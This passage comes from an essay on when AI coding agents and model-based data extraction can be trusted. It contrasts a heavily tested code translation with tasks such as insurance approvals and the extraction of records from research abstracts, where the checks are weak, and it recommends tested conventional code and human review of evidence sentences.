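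Later use supports Sumner. Claude Code has run on the translated version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust code in an installed copy. The first stable release followed on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). Nineteen known faults is a small number for a program of this size, although there may be others that nobody has noticed.

### Work without such checks

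Gergely says that repeating this success requires, among other things, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Many tasks can't be tested that thoroughly. Pan and colleagues note that coding agents are unusual in having fast automatic checks. One team they interviewed builds agents for insurance approvals, where mistakes come to light only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

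Similarly, the research group has no older program that produces correct records from new abstracts, and its labelled examples cover only a tiny share of the abstracts it will receive. Rerunning the job until every record passes would not ensure that the records are correct, because some false records pass the group's checks.

The group can still move part of the work into ordinary code, which can be tested more thoroughly. For instance, a model could write the program that reads trial registrations and compares participant counts. Engineers could test that program on thousands of past registrations, then run it every night without calling a model. This won't work for the main result, because authors phrase it in too many ways for simple rules to compare. If researchers need that field to be exact, the safest course is to display the evidence sentence beside it and have them read that sentence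 before they use the result.
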